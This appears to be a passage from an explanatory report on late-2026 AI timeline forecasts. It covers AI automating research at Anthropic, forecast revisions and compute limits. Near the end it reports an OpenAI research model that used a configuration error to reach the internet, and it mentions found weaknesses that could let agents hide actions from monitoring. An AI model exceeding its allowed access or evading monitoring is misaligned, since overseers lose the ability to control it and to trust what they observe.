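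The November forecasts are much closer together on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the event closest to self-training. The AI Futures Project thinks one is likely in 2027. thezvi puts the chance of that a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow things down.

Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26% in August, according to company figures that Patel quotes. Todd extends that trend in a comment quoted by thezvi, and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

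### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In its April 2025 scenario, AI automates coding in 2027. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. An important reason was that the group now expected research to speed up less before full automation. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that lowering this expectation was a mistake.

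Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in January that events were running "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. He added that the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Some newspapers had treated the new model as a simple three-year delay. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By April the group was moving its dates earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

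Whether the scenario was too fast depends on which prediction we check. If METR's figures are right, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam points out that in the scenario, agents would by now be completing tasks that take people months, more than 100 times as long as the tasks he finds agents completing reliably at OpenAI and Google. Its authors had warned that real tasks would be harder than METR's, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The scenario tied the speedup to agents that could work alone for much longer, but both results make sense if AI has sped up research mostly by assisting people.

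Expert panels have tended to be too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Progress has also surprised specialists. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded the revised ones.

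Some forecasts were too bold. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. The deadline has not quite passed, but Anthropic agreed in November that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In spring 2026, Todd predicted that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, and said the result would test whether progress was accelerating. Naam's figure was only 4 hours, but a single measurement this noisy can't settle that question.

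*METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. The public index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, which leaves 2027.

### Who changed their minds in November

Several people who already took the possibility of rapid change seriously, including Greenblatt, changed their views because of METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given a speedup like the one in the data only about a 4% chance. He now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

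Patel's change of view was larger. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He gives METR's report as one reason for the change, but gives more weight to models' rapid progress in mathematics, from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving famous open problems. Patel wrote that AI matching the best human researchers was a couple of years away and *possibly* only months, which Salvaggio's reply shortens to "a couple of months away".

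Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. Mother Jones reports that this view is still an outlier, and that most people who worry about extreme risks expect them to be years away.

These changes of mind are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the people know one another and they were reacting to the same report. Anthropic had removed most of the report's best evidence. Not everyone was persuaded. Naam, who looked mainly at OpenAI's data, became more confident that the well-known forecasts were too fast.

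### What could slow the trend

Compute for reinforcement learning may not keep growing as fast as it has. Until recently it was a small share of training compute, so laboratories could increase it much faster than the total. Suppose it starts at 5% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. A fourth year of such growth would require almost twice the laboratory's total compute, so from then on reinforcement learning could grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* expected this limit to bring the doubling time back to about 7 months. The same post discusses Ord's argument that much of the recent progress came from letting models use more compute on each answer, which also gets expensive.

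The post also gives a reason for doubt. Horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025 even though training compute grew no faster than before, so a new method can raise the pace without compute growing any faster. Reinforcement learning was one such method, and labs may find another.

Chips and data centres limit growth more directly. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained that OpenAI had not made GPT-5 a hundred times larger than its predecessor because a pretraining run of that size would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for serving users. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to multiply its computing capacity by ten each year, or by about five if it released one every three years. New data centres also need electricity, and power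 stations and transmission lines can take longer to build than the data centres.

Prices suggest that chips were already scarce in the spring. Todd reported that the cost of renting computing power had risen 30% in four months, though it had historically fallen about 30% a year. Scarcity slows anyone who wants more chips, but it also reflects how much buyers think they can earn from AI, which encourages companies to build more. *METR Time Horizons* argues that computing power can't keep growing at the same rate for long after 2030, because that would cost trillions of dollars. METR saw no sign that compute would halt Anthropic's progress within a year, so this limit matters less for forecasts of 2027 than for forecasts of 2032.

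Laboratories could also choose to pause training, as OpenAI did in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now trains them without internet access.

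A pause that short hardly changes a forecast. If all progress had stopped for 11 days while horizons were doubling every 4 months, they would have ended up about 6% shorter than otherwise. A year's pause would prevent three doublings and leave horizons at an eighth of the length they would have reached. Pauses would have these effects only if other laboratories stopped too, because otherwise they would keep advancing the frontier.

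Another incident could bring a longer stop. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

A coordinated slowdown would need a way to measure how fast each laboratory was moving. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figures to pace development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A company can calculate it for every pretrained model, but it would miss progress from post-training or from better software around the model.
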